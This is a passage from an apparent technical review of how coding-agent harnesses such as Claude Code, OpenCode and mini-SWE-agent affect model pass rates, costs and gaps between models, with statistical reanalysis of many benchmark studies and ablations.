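Swapping the harness changed about as many outcomes as rerunning the old one, and swapping the model changed twice as many. The file overlaps differ less across these comparisons because most of these fixes touch one file, and most attempts find it.

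The harness may still matter where the percentages in the middle column are equal. A rerun that changes six outcomes will usually gain about three tasks and lose about three, while a better harness could gain all six. So Liu and Han also checked whether the same harness repeatedly succeeded on the same tasks. With the two Qwen models, there were 12 cases in which a pair of harnesses got different results on a task in both of two runs. The same harness succeeded both times in five cases, and the successful harness changed in seven. That looks like chance, though 12 cases is very few.

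The pass rates are better evidence. On the hard set, each of the three harnesses came first with two models, and two harnesses tied for first with the seventh. Averaged over all seven models, no two harnesses differed by more than 1.5 percentage points. On the large set, twelve comparisons each tested two harnesses with the same model, and in eight of them the 90% interval rules out a gap of more than 5 points. Claude Code sends the most standing text with each call and mini-SWE-agent the least, yet they were 0.2 points apart on average, and the interval rules out an average gap of more than 2 points. For any single model, 5 points is a safer limit than 2.

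Claude Opus 5.5 should have done best in Claude Code, its native harness. On the hard set, it passed 36, 37 and 36 tasks in three Claude Code runs, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode. On the large set, Claude Code led by about 2 points, with an interval from roughly 0 to 4. But of the 391 tasks the model completed in all three harnesses, it passed 358 in all three and failed 15 in all three, so the results differed on only 18.

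DeepSeek-V4-Flash had no visible advantage in DeepSeek's own harness either. It passed 21 of the hard tasks there and between 19 and 23 in the other three harnesses. Liu and Han ran a spreadsheet benchmark with one model, and the intervals exclude gaps between harnesses of more than 2 points. On a data-analysis benchmark, Claude Code ranked first in the first run and last in the second.

The results for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the large set show how a single run can mislead. In the first run, the three harnesses finished within 0.2 points of each other. In the second, OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by 3.4 points, which was statistically significant after a correction for testing several pairs (p = 0.024). Over both runs, the gap was 1.8 points and no longer significant.

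### What a few dozen tasks can detect

Suppose two harnesses each attempt the 45 hard tasks once and disagree on six, which is about the usual number. The 39 tasks on which they agree don't help to decide which harness is better. If the two are equally good, each disagreement is a coin toss, and the probability that all six favour the same harness is 2 × (1/2)⁶ = 1/32, or p = 0.03. That is only just below the usual threshold of 0.05, and a split of five to one gives p = 0.22. If the harnesses disagree on only five tasks, p is 0.06 even when all five favour the same harness.

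Six tasks out of 45 is a gap of 13 percentage points. Liu and Han calculate that a test of this size would detect a true gap that large only about half the time.

If two runs disagree on 14% of 445 tasks, they disagree on about 62. With no real difference between the setups, each disagreement is equally likely to favour either one. A split of 40 to 22 would therefore be statistically significant, although it is a gap of only 4 percentage points. A real difference has to be about 5 points to be detected four times in five.

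Small tests are equally weak evidence that harnesses perform the same. The Belgian research centre imec ran Claude Code, Codex and Pi on 64 tasks with two models. With GLM-5.3-Flash they solved 32, 33 and 32 tasks, and with Qwen3.8-27B they solved 33, 31 and 28. imec's *Does your harness matter more than your model?* concludes that the choice among popular harnesses barely affects accuracy. That may well be right, but the Qwen scores span about 8 percentage points, and 64 tasks are too few to establish whether that gap is real.

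### OpenCode behind on one model and ahead on another

Liu and Han did find harness effects in particular pairings. In the best-measured one, Qwen3.8-27B passed 70.1% of tasks in the large set with OpenCode, 78.2% with Claude Code and 79.3% with mini-SWE-agent. Each harness ran only once, but a gap of 8 to 9 points on 445 tasks is well beyond what luck would explain under the coin-toss test.

The probable cause is a limit on the length of a single response. Qwen sometimes reasons for so long that it reaches the limit before taking any action. This happened on 52 tasks in Claude Code, which nearly always prompted the model to continue. OpenCode doesn't prompt it to continue, and in 34 of its attempts the cut-off response was the last step. Of those attempts, 33 failed, nearly all with the repository unchanged.

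The follow-up tests support this explanation but don't settle it. Dropping every task on which either harness hit a limit cuts OpenCode's deficit by about half, to 3.4 points against Claude Code and 4.6 against mini-SWE-agent, though this may also remove some tasks that were hard for other reasons. Raising the limit fourfold on 73 affected tasks, with two attempts at each, increased the passes from 86 to 99 out of 146 (p = 0.076). Adding Claude Code's "carry on" prompt to OpenCode helped less, raising the pass rate from 59% to 63% on 41 tasks. Most of those attempts weren't cut off the second time, so the prompt was rarely needed.

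With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode was ahead instead, passing 27 of the 45 hard tasks in both runs while mini-SWE-agent passed 21 and 20. That is a lead of 14 points, with a 90% interval from 7 to 23. Nobody has identified a cause. The two harnesses were less than 2 points apart on the large set, and OpenCode's lead over both sets together was about 3 points. The 14-point lead was also the largest of 21 gaps on the hard set, and the largest of many noisy estimates is usually too large. Still, OpenCode's position relative to the other two harnesses varied between models more than chance would easily explain (p = 0.013 and 0.019, before any correction). A developer who chose a harness by testing on Qwen and then switched to DeepSeek would have ended up with the weaker harness for DeepSeek.

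An obvious fault in a harness may lower the score only slightly. Mini-SWE-agent has no context management, and with Qwen3.8-27B it overflowed the context window on 11 of the 45 hard tasks. The model solved only three of those 11 in the other harnesses, so it would probably have failed most of them anyway.

### Larger and private task sets

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) repaired the SWE-bench Pro tasks, kept 642 of them, and ran three open-weight models in three harnesses.

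| Pass rate (%) | mini-SWE-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6 | 96.6 | 96.4 |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5 | 96.0 | 97.7 |
| Inkling | 89.9 | 84.1 | 91.6 |

They found that the task accounts for 32% of the variation in whether a single attempt passes, the model for 2.7%, the harness for 0.3% and the interaction between model and harness for 0.4%. They attribute the remaining 65% to variation between runs. But each combination of model and harness has only one counted attempt per task, so the 65% also includes the effect of some tasks suiting a particular model or harness.

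These percentages are much smaller than those in the previous section because individual passes and failures are noisy. If we average over the tasks first, as we did there, the model accounts for about 80% of the variation in this table, the harness for 9% and the interaction for 11%.

Most of that 80% comes from Inkling, the weakest of the three models. Without it, the shares become roughly 33% for the model, 17% for the harness and 50% for the interaction. These shares mean very little because they are calculated from six scores that all fall between 95.6 and 97.7. As in Zhang and colleagues' grid, the two remaining models are too alike to show how much the choice of model matters in general.

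Three models are also too few to show how common exceptions are. Inkling's gap between harnesses is real, since OpenCode solved 66 tasks that Pi failed and Pi solved 18 that OpenCode failed. But a third of models could have such a gap, or far fewer.

The experiment probably makes the harnesses look more alike than they are. Most scores are close to 100%, which leaves little room for a gap, and attempts that timed out without passing got a second try, which helps slow harnesses most.

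Public tasks may also hide harness differences, since a model that remembers a fix from its training data can apply it in any harness. *Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026) used 61 tasks from three private codebases and 19 programming-contest problems published after the models' training cutoffs. Claude Opus 4.8 ran in Anthropic's Agent SDK and GPT-5.5 ran in Codex. Both models also ran in a generic harness called deepagents, with two attempts per task. The native harness scored 1.25 points lower than deepagents for Opus and 1.25 points higher for GPT-5.5. The intervals are about ±9 points for Opus and ±6 for GPT-5.5, so these results are far from proving that the harnesses are equal.

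For Opus, the average hides two opposite results:

| Claude Opus 4.8, pass rate (%) | Native harness | deepagents | Native lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repository tasks (61) | 37.7 | 46.7 | −9.0 |
| Contest problems (19) | 84.2 | 60.5 | +23.7 |

If the test had contained equal numbers of each kind, the native harness would have led by about 7 points. When Arjmandi shuffled the task labels at random, a contrast this large appeared only 0.3% of the time. However, Arjmandi chose this split after seeing the results and could have divided the tasks in other ways. GPT-5.5's results can't confirm the pattern on contest problems because it solved all of them in both harnesses. The task pool isn't typical either, since 24 of the 80 tasks were included because the two native setups got different results on them in a screening run. The pattern is a good reason to run a proper experiment on task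 type, but I wouldn't choose a harness based on it.

 

The generic harness was also slower. It reached the 20-minute limit in 32 of 160 Opus runs, compared with one for the native harness. In 11 of those 32 runs it had already produced a working patch, so a longer limit might have raised its score.

### Twenty requests in a row

Small differences might add up when an agent keeps building on its own code. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) gave agents chains of 20 requests on one repository without telling them whether earlier requests had succeeded. A chain counts as complete if the final code passes all the hidden tests. The main experiment used mini-SWE-agent. As a check, Cuadron and Gupta ran four models on 58 of the chains in Codex, OpenHands and Pi.

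| Chains completed (of 58) | mini-SWE-agent | Codex | OpenHands | Pi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 39 | 31 | 34 | 35 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 32 | 28 | 32 | 23 |
| Kimi K3 | 30 | 27 | 28 | 22 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 32 | 15 | 22 | 24 |

No model completed more chains after the switch. The changes range from 0 to −29 points, and five of the twelve intervals lie entirely below zero. Cuadron and Gupta correctly conclude that a different harness doesn't help, but some of these harnesses clearly hurt performance. GLM-5.3-Flash broke a previously passing test in 36 chains in Codex but only 15 in mini-SWE-agent.

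Opus 5.5's lead in mini-SWE-agent disappears under a stricter count, in which every request must pass at its own step and no working test may ever break. By that count, it completed 29 chains in mini-SWE-agent and 27, 30 and 29 in the other harnesses. The lead came from chains in which something went wrong and later work repaired it. Each chain was run only once per harness, and all three comparisons use the same mini-SWE-agent run, so a lucky run there would make every alternative look worse.

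### Results that point the other way

*Pairing Matters* (2026) tested lightweight models in six harnesses and found that the same model often solved different tasks in different harnesses. GLM-4.7-F solved 62 tasks in at least one harness but only 15 in all six. Qwen3-Coder solved 79 in at least one and 5 in all six.

Identical runs don't overlap much either, so this doesn't necessarily contradict Liu and Han. Bjarnason and colleagues ran DeepSWE-preview repeatedly in one harness and estimated that, in five attempts, it would solve 52.9% of tasks at least once and only 15.5% every time. The second figure is 29% of the first. GLM-4.7-F's 15 out of 62 is 24%, over six attempts rather than five, so reruns in a single harness might have produced much the same overlap. Qwen3-Coder's 6% is much lower, which suggests that the harness did matter for that model. The models and tasks differ, so this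 is only a rough check.

*When Agents Fail* (2026), whose benchmarks include SWE-bench-45, reports that changing the harness can reverse the ranking of models within a benchmark. On Liu and Han's 45 hard tasks, a rerun alone moved some scores by three tasks, enough to swap two closely matched models.

*ShellBench* (2026) covers more models, though its tasks are everyday jobs rather than mainly coding. It tests eleven models in five harnesses and compares each score with that model's own average. The typical deviation was 1.4 points in OpenClaw and 4.7 in Claude Code, with the other three harnesses in between. As in the coding results, most model-harness pairs showed modest differences and a few showed large ones. In Claude Code, Meta's Muse Wonder Full scored 9.2 points below its average and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 8.2 below.

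### Where the extra tokens come from

Harnesses can differ much more in cost than in pass rate, but this depends on the model. Liu and Han found that the most expensive harness cost less than 10% more than the cheapest with Claude Opus 5.5 on the hard set. With GLM-5.3-Flash on the same tasks, the most expensive harness cost 3.2 times as much as the cheapest in one run and 4.0 times as much in the next.

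The bill depends on how much fixed text the harness sends with every call, how much of the conversation it keeps, and how many calls the model makes. The first GLM-5.3-Flash run shows how these combine.

| Average per task | Claude Code | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed text per call (tokens) | 16,600 | 800 | 7,000 |
| Total input per call (tokens) | 75,300 | 45,900 | 35,000 |
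| Calls | 88 | 80 | 55 |
| Total input (millions of tokens) | 6.6 | 3.7 | 1.9 |
| Cost (yuan) | 1.81 | 0.97 | 0.56 |

Claude Code's long system prompt and tool definitions account for only about 1.5 million of the 6.6 million tokens it used over 88 calls. Most of the rest is conversation. With this model, Claude Code typically let the conversation reach 168,000 tokens before summarising it, while OpenCode's threshold was 78,000. Claude Code also appears to resend the model's earlier reasoning. The extra tokens did not clearly improve the results. Over two runs, the model passed 41 of 90 attempts in Claude Code and 36 of 90 in OpenCode, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

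With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the number of calls affected token use more than the length of the harness's prompt did. The model made 141 calls per task in mini-SWE-agent and 104 in Claude Code, and each call resent the conversation, which grew with every call. As a result, mini-SWE-agent used the most tokens even though it had the shortest prompt.

Dan and colleagues also found that the effect of changing the harness depended on the model. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in Pi and 2.6 million in mini-SWE-agent, while GLM-5.3 used between 3.5 and 3.7 million in all three harnesses.

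For anyone renting the hardware, running time matters more than token prices. imec paid about $23 in GPU time to run its 64 tasks with GLM-5.3-Flash in Codex, and $45 in either Claude Code or Pi, because the Codex run finished in half the time. With Qwen3.8-27B, the run cost between $9 and $10.30 in all three harnesses.

Faults in a harness can add more to the cost than its design does. One release of Claude Code broke the reuse of earlier computation, which cut the share of input the server could reuse from 97% to 30%. In Pi, one or two agents per run got stuck repeating the same text until a four-hour limit stopped them. imec left those runs out of its figures, so its published cost for Pi is lower than its actual cost.

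Token counts also need checking against a bill, because some software includes reused tokens in its input count and some lists them separately. Arjmandi's first version counted them twice for deepagents. It reported that deepagents cost 2.6 times as much per solved task as the native harness with Opus, and 1.8 times as much with GPT-5.5. The corrected ratios are 1.3 to 1.6 with Opus and 1.2 with GPT-5.5. The Opus figure is still uncertain because 58 runs on the Anthropic account left no usage record. The true ratio could be from 0.7 to 2.3, depending on which harness those runs belong to.

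### Why single runs show larger gaps

Ordinary harnesses are usually within about 5 points of each other, but many earlier comparisons found larger gaps. Chance explains some of the difference, especially when people report the gap between the best and worst of several harnesses. If three identical harnesses each attempt 50 tasks once, and any two runs disagree on 14% of them, the best and worst will be about 6 points apart on average. The largest gap Vats and Golev found, also with three harnesses and 50 tasks, was 8 points.

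Limits on time or tokens can also create a gap. In finished runs of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the three harnesses had passed between 82.7% and 82.9% of the large set. Liu and Han rescored those runs, counting every attempt that had used more than about 7,900 output tokens as a failure. The scores fell to 53.5% for Claude Code, 49.2% for OpenCode and 33.7% for mini-SWE-agent. The runs were the same, but a 20-point gap appeared because some harnesses had used more tokens to finish the work. This fits the Terminal-Bench result in which a larger budget closed the gap between Codex and Terminus 2.

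Other large gaps come from a harness poorly connected to the benchmark, as with Zheng and colleagues' bare adapter, or from a model that can't work around a missing tool, as with Yao and colleagues' small Qwen model in Goose. These gaps can be repeatable, but we can't use them to predict how a different model or a properly connected harness would behave.

Some large gaps between harnesses remain after averaging over reruns. Over ten runs each, Bjarnason and colleagues found that Devstral-2, a coding model from Mistral, averaged 63.5% in their own minimal harness, nano-agent, and 34.9% in the research harness R2E-Gym. Qwen3-32B did better in R2E-Gym, averaging 23.9% there and 16.4% in nano-agent. They don't explain Devstral-2's 29-point gap, though R2E-Gym allowed 100 tool calls per task and nano-agent allowed 500. With sampling turned off, Devstral-2 averaged 35% on a single attempt in R2E-Gym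 but would solve about 60% of the tasks at least once in five attempts, so it could solve more of the tasks there than it did on a typical attempt.

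## Whether a better harness narrows the gap between models

Some models depend on their harness more than others do. If these are usually the weaker models, a good harness should narrow the gap between models, and a developer who has one could buy a cheaper model and lose little performance. The evidence supports this for bug fixing, at least between models of clearly different strength. On longer and more open-ended work, stronger models sometimes gain more from a better harness, which widens the gap.

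The quantity to measure is how much the gap between two models shrinks:

**narrowing = gap in the minimal harness − gap in the richer harness**

The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* compares three sizes of GPT-5.4 in Terminus 2, which offers only a command line, and in OpenAI's Codex.

| Pass rate (%) | Terminus 2 | Codex | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.5 | 54.7 | 4.2 |
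| GPT-5.4 mini | 38.3 | 50.7 | 12.4 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.4 | 52.1 | 14.7 |

GPT-5.4 leads nano by 13.1 points in Terminus 2 and by 2.6 in Codex, so the gap narrows by 10.5 points. Subtracting GPT-5.4's gain from nano's gain when both switch from Terminus 2 to Codex gives the same number. A harness that adds 10 points to every model therefore leaves the gap unchanged. A negative result means the gap grew, and a result larger than the original gap means the models swapped places.

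Because the measure combines four scores, it is noisier than any one of them. Bjarnason and colleagues found a typical standard deviation of 1.5 points between reruns, which gives the narrowing a standard deviation of 3 points. With one run of each pair, the gap would appear to change by more than 3 points about a third of the time even if the true gap stayed the same. The GPT-5.4 result is well above 3 points, but several of the results below are not.

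### One harness for all, or one for each

Two models can both move to the same richer harness, or each can move to its own native one. With separate harnesses, the gap between the models includes any difference in the harnesses' general quality, which a shared harness would cancel out. The GPT-5.4 comparison avoids this problem because Codex is native to all three models.

On Endor Labs' security tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 led GPT-5.5 by 13.9 points when each ran in its native harness, but trailed by 5.0 when both ran in Cursor. Those are the corrected figures. The investor Tunguz, in *aftermarket harnesses*, quotes earlier ones, in which Opus led by 25.7 points in the native harnesses and by 3.9 in Cursor. He concludes that harnesses affect performance more than models do, but one closely matched pair is too little evidence for that. Still, the native scores alone would make Opus look like a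 much better model, when most of its lead came from GPT-5.5's poor results in Codex.

A shared harness can also be unfair if it is native to one of the models. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Final Scores*, gave agents 36 long tasks, such as speeding up code or training a model, and scored the results from 0 to 1. They ran Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7-Code three times per task in Claude Code, in each model's native harness and in OpenCode. Weighting their category scores by the number of tasks gives these gaps:

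| Lead of Opus 4.7 over Kimi K2.7-Code | Average of three runs | Best of three runs |
|---|---|---|
| Both in Claude Code | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| Each in its native harness | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Both in OpenCode | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Moving Kimi to its native harness cuts its average gap with Opus by about a third. But moving both models to OpenCode cuts the gap just as much, so Kimi probably gained from leaving Claude Code, Opus's native harness, rather than from anything special about its own. The best-of-three gap doesn't narrow in OpenCode, because Opus's best runs improved there. Li and colleagues conclude that the harness mainly affects how consistently a model does its best work. The order of the three models never changed.

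Developers can also keep one harness and adapt parts of it to each model family. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) reports that a simple harness adapted this way matched or beat the developers' published scores in 61 of 66 cases, allowing for statistical error. If so, a model that does badly in a generic harness may need only a few changes to its tools, such as a different way of making edits.

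### Ten models from weak to strong

In *Beyond the Model*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the benefit of a richer harness falls steadily as models improve. Two or three models would be too few to show this, so they used five Qwen and five DeepSeek models, ranked by an outside index of coding ability. They ran each model in mini-SWE-agent and in OpenCode on samples from three benchmarks.

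On 300 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, OpenCode's advantage fell from 6.0 points (18 tasks) with Qwen3-Max, the weakest Qwen model, to 2.67 points (8 tasks) with Qwen3.7-Max, the strongest. This narrowing of 3.3 points could easily be chance, since its standard deviation would be nearly 4 points if these runs varied as much as Bjarnason and colleagues' did. But the advantage shrank gradually across the five models, which makes the trend more believable.

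Hu and colleagues found the same pattern in older results from the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard. Claude 4 Sonnet led Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 12.1 points in mini-SWE-agent, by 6.6 in the more elaborate SWE-agent and by 4.0 in OpenHands.

Among the DeepSeek models, OpenCode helped the intermediate ones most. It barely helped DeepSeek-R1, the oldest and weakest, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved only two more of the 300 tasks with it (34.3% against 33.7%). Hu and colleagues suggest that a model has to be good enough to use a complex harness, but a very good one can solve many of the tasks without it. R1 made only 8 tool calls per task in OpenCode, compared with 35 for V3 and 74 for V3.1, so it had little chance to benefit from better tools for exploring the repository.

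Alternatively, R1 may have solved too few tasks in either harness for a difference to show. Under either explanation, OpenCode widens the gap between R1 and V3.1 but narrows the gap between V3.1 and V4-Pro, so whether a better harness narrows the gap depends on which two models a developer is comparing.

Hu and colleagues also turned off the models' extended reasoning, which most developers would leave on for hard problems. The models may need less help from a harness when they can reason at length.

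The other two benchmarks involve less familiar work. In ProgramBench, the agent can run a finished program but has to write its own version from scratch, often tens of thousands of lines. In GitTaskBench, the agent has to work out how to use an existing repository for a practical job. On 70 ProgramBench tasks, only the newest models, such as Qwen3.7-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, gained consistently from OpenCode. On GitTaskBench, the gains began with Qwen3.6-Max and DeepSeek-V3.1. A harness that helps only the stronger models widens the gap between them and the weaker ones.

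GitTaskBench has only 54 tasks, so each is worth almost 2 points, and it is uncertain exactly which model is the first to gain. Hu and colleagues ran the two strongest models on all 200 ProgramBench tasks and added Claude Code to the harnesses tested. DeepSeek-V4-Pro led Qwen3.7-Max by 2.3 points in mini-SWE-agent, 0.8 in OpenCode and 0.4 in Claude Code. Both models gained 7 to 10 points from the richer harnesses, so a harness can help two good models a lot and hardly affect the choice between them.

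The task could matter because, as Hu and colleagues point out, bug fixing follows a fairly fixed routine and usually touches few files. Developers may also have trained their models heavily on it, so a strong model would already know the routine that a harness would otherwise supply. Writing a whole program leaves more for the harness to organise, but the model has to make good use of that help.

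Whether a harness narrows the gap also depends on the kind of help it gives. Ready-made tools and planning steps do narrow it. Wang (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, found that ready-made tools helped models that were bad at using the command line, while a planning step made weaker models more accurate but mostly saved money for stronger ones.

A harness that relies on the model's own judgement can widen the gap between models. *Harness-Zero* (2026) describes a design in which the same model also acts as a reviewer that can replace the agent's next step. On a task outside coding, this design beat an automatically optimised harness by 1 point with GPT-5.6 Sol and by 4 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but did 12 points worse with the small Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The small model's reviewer replaced two thirds of the steps it looked at, and its changes did more harm than good.

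In *The Harness Effect*, Ali, Novik and colleagues (2026) present the most striking evidence that a better harness widens the gap between models. They moved six models from a conventional harness to one made by the company Writer, and the models that were stronger to begin with improved more in quality (r = 0.99 between original strength and gain). But the tasks were 22 general office tasks, and average quality rose only from 0.78 to 0.81. The correlation is also weak evidence that the gap widened much, because raising every score by the same 4% would produce a near-perfect correlation too and hardly change the gap. All six models became 33% to 61% cheaper to run.

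### Current models in native and generic harnesses

The most recent data come from the finance software company Ramp, which ran coding agents in their native harnesses and in a generic one with only a command line. *Smart models probably don't need their own harness* (micjm, 2026) reanalysed the results and listed the three models that lost most in the generic harness and the three that lost least. The index in the table is Artificial Analysis's general measure of model ability.

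| Model | Index | Native (%) | Generic (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 62 | 73.4 | 73.0 | −0.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52 | 67.8 | 71.2 | +3.4 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 42 | 70.4 | 60.6 | −9.8 |
| Muse Wonder | 41 | 58.6 | 57.8 | −0.8 |
| Grok 4.7 | 35 | 64.4 | 55.4 | −9.0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 21 | 52.4 | 42.6 | −9.8 |

The gap between the best and worst of these six models is 21.0 points in their native harnesses and 30.4 in the generic one, so by this measure native harnesses narrow the gap by 9.4 points.

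That figure is almost certainly too high for a typical pair of models. Fable 5.2 tops both ranges and Luna is at the bottom of both, so the narrowing is Luna's loss of 9.8 points minus Fable's loss of 0.4. Both models are in the table because their losses were extreme, and luck will have helped put some of the six models there.

The analysis of all 13 models is a fairer test. micjm plotted each model's change against its index score and found that more capable models tended to lose less. This is suggestive, since a trend at least this strong would appear about 5% of the time if there were no relationship (p = 0.051). But the index score accounts for only about 30% of the variation (R² = 0.304). Terra and Muse Wonder, for example, have nearly the same score, yet Terra lost 9 points more.

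Part of the explanation may be that the native harnesses differ in quality. A model's score can drop a lot in the generic harness either because the model needs help or because its developer built an especially good native harness. The trend also doesn't hold at the very top. Fable 5.2 leads Opus 5.5 by 5.6 points in Claude Code but by only 1.8 in the generic harness, so the native harness widens the gap between them.

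In other comparisons of strong models, switching from a generic harness to the models' native ones has slightly narrowed the gap in some cases and slightly widened it in others. On the Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard, Claude Fable 5 leads GPT-5.5 by 2.2 points in Terminus 2, while GPT-5.5 leads by 0.3 in the native harnesses. Each score has a margin of error of about 2 points, so the change in leader could be due to chance. In Arjmandi's tests on mostly private code, GPT-5.5 led Opus 4.8 by 6.9 points in the native harnesses and 4.4 in the generic one, but this difference is also too small to trust.

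A fuller shared harness also doesn't reliably narrow the gap between models that perform similarly. In Zhang and colleagues' grid, the best and worst of the three models were 3.0 points apart in the minimal harness and 5.0 in the full one. When models start this close, the gap can't shrink much, and a harness that suits one of them slightly better is enough to widen it.

### A cheap model with extra checks

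In *Are Harnesses Worth the Cost?*, Jain (2026) tested whether extra guidance and checks could make a cheap model as reliable as an expensive one. The agents had to build a service that searches for products, validates requests and replies, and publishes the first result to a message queue. Every run included a detailed brief, and half also included API specifications, examples and tools for checking the work during the run. Jain calls these additions a harness, although GPT-6 Sol ran in Codex with or without them. A run succeeded only if the service passed all 178 acceptance tests.

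| | Without additions | With additions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol, successful runs | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| GPT-6 Luna, successful runs | 3 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

Luna's improvement is unlikely to be luck, because a split this uneven would happen only about 3 times in 1,000 if the additions made no difference. Luna with the additions cost $0.27 per run, a third less than Sol without them ($0.41). For Sol, the additions raised the cost per run to $2.68 and nearly tripled the running time, without increasing the number of successful runs.

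For someone who needs this service built, the gap closed, but Luna with checks may still be less capable than Sol. Sol had already reached 10 out of 10, so the experiment couldn't have detected any benefit to Sol from the checks. Ten successes also don't rule out a fair amount of unreliability, since an agent that succeeds 80% of the time will pass ten runs in a row about one time in nine.

The all-or-nothing rule also affects the size of the gap. A service that failed one test out of 178 counted the same as one that didn't start, so Luna may have been close to success in some of its failed runs. Because the additions included specifications and examples, some of Luna's improvement may have come from having more information about the task rather than from checking its work.

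### When scores meet a ceiling

In an invented example, model A passes 90% of tasks, model B passes 70%, and a better harness fixes half of each model's failures. A then passes 95% and B passes 85%, so the gap falls from 20 percentage points to 10. It narrows only because B had more failures to fix, and B still fails three times as often as A.

A stronger model has fewer failures left to fix, and comparing the share of failures each model lost accounts for this. In the GPT-5.4 comparison, Codex removed 23% of nano's failures but only 8% of the full model's, so the full model's smaller room to improve doesn't explain why the gap narrowed. The real ceiling may be below 100%, though. According to Fullscript's *benchmarking the agents that write our code*, an OpenAI audit in July 2026 found that 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken. If we assume that nobody could pass any of those, Codex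 removed 45% of nano's other failures and 22% of GPT-5.4's, so the smaller model still gained more.

Models can get similar scores on an easy benchmark even in a minimal harness. When the testing company Vals AI ran SWE-bench Verified in one, Claude Opus 5, DeepSeek V4 Pro, GPT-5.6 Sol, Grok 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Terra each passed between 95% and 97% of the tasks. In February, OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) had already recommended dropping the benchmark because some of its tests were faulty and solutions had leaked into training data.

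On harder tasks, the gap between the same models widens again. Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, both in Claude Code, are 4.9 points apart on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and 12.7 on version 3.0. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) shows the same pattern for six newer models, including Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Their scores span 7.6 points on FrontierCode 1.1 and 21.6 on version 2.0, which has larger tasks and stricter grading. Someone who changed the harness between two such versions could easily mistake the effect of the tasks for an effect of the harness.

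How a benchmark counts success can also hide or reveal a gap. In *ViBench 2.0*, Catasta (2026) had agents build 17 web products through a long series of feature requests, then checked the finished products with 544 test plans. The three strongest models passed up to 98% of the plans but delivered a fully working product in at most 65% of builds.

A rough calculation shows why these figures can differ so much. Each product has 32 plans on average. If failures were independent, a model that passed 98% of plans would pass all 32 in 52% of builds, and one that passed 96% would do so in only 27%. So with a given harness, two models could pass nearly the same share of plans but differ considerably in how often they produce a working product.

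Models with identical scores can solve different tasks. Snorkel AI (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each solved 33 tasks on its Senior SWE-Bench, a score of 34.7%. All three solved only 13 tasks in common, and together they solved 55. Some of that difference would appear between reruns of a single model, but a team could still solve more tasks by trying a second model than the tied scores suggest.

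Models with equal scores can also differ in cost and speed. On a benchmark from the web framework project Ruby on Rails (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 each solved 58 of 63 runs. Fable 5.1 cost $75 for the whole set and took a median of 5.4 minutes per run, while Opus 5 cost $120 and took 9.7 minutes.

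## Experiments that change one part of the harness

An ablation measures how much one part of a harness contributes. The experimenter removes that part, leaves the rest alone, reruns the same tasks and compares the scores. A comparison between OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent can't isolate the effect of one part, because the two harnesses differ in their tools, prompts, context management and much else. *Code Isn't Memory* (2026) reports an ablation that runs the harness SuperCoder with and without two code-search tools and changes nothing else.

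An experiment that removes one part of a harness measures that part's effect only in that harness. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) gives the example of a search tool that helps only when a summariser shortens its output. Removing the tool from a harness that has the summariser lowers the score, but this doesn't show whether the tool would help in a harness without one.

The results also depend on whether the experimenter removes parts from a full harness or adds them to a bare one. If two parts do the same job, removing either one from the full harness doesn't hurt performance, so both look useless. Adding parts one at a time to a bare harness has a different problem, because two parts that only work together will both look useless. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) avoids this second mistake by testing combinations.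 It switches four parts on or off and runs eight of the 16 possible combinations, chosen so that the effect of a single part can be separated from the effect of a pair.

*More Is Not Always Better* (Liu, 2026) tested all 32 combinations of five harness parts, though on general questions and arithmetic rather than code. With the small model Llama 3.1 8B, a harness with only tools scored 0.233 on the general questions, averaged over ten runs. Adding a step in which the model reviews its own work lowered that to 0.193. When the harness also told the model to reason step by step, adding the review step changed the score from 0.215 to 0.220. An ablation would therefore find the review step harmful in the first harness but harmless in the second.

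Liu also reports that some smaller set of parts always did at least as well as all five. That alone is weak evidence, because the best of 31 noisy scores will usually beat any one score. The ten-run comparison is stronger evidence, with all five parts together scoring 0.177, well below tools alone (p = 0.023). With Claude Haiku 4.5, the combinations Liu tried scored almost the same.

Experimenters also have to check that the agent used the part at all. Jarmak describes a benchmark task that looked ideal for testing a tool, but an agent worked on it for 41 turns without calling the tool. Dropping such tasks is reasonable if experimenters choose the rule for dropping them before anyone sees the scores.

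### Room in the context window

Context management has the largest measured effect of any part, but only when the context window is small for the task. In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis (2026) compared two configurations of a harness called Yuj. The first sends the model the whole conversation at every step and ends the run when the conversation no longer fits in the window. The second starts trimming when the prompt fills half the window. It keeps the model's own messages and the four newest tool results in full, and cuts the middle out of older results, leaving less text the older the result is.

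The main experiment used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open-weight model, with one run per task in each configuration.

| Benchmark | Window (tokens) | Solved with full history | Solved with trimming |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (169 tasks) | 20,480 | 43 | 72 |
| | 43,008 | 76 | 87 |
| | 262,144 | 102 | 101 |
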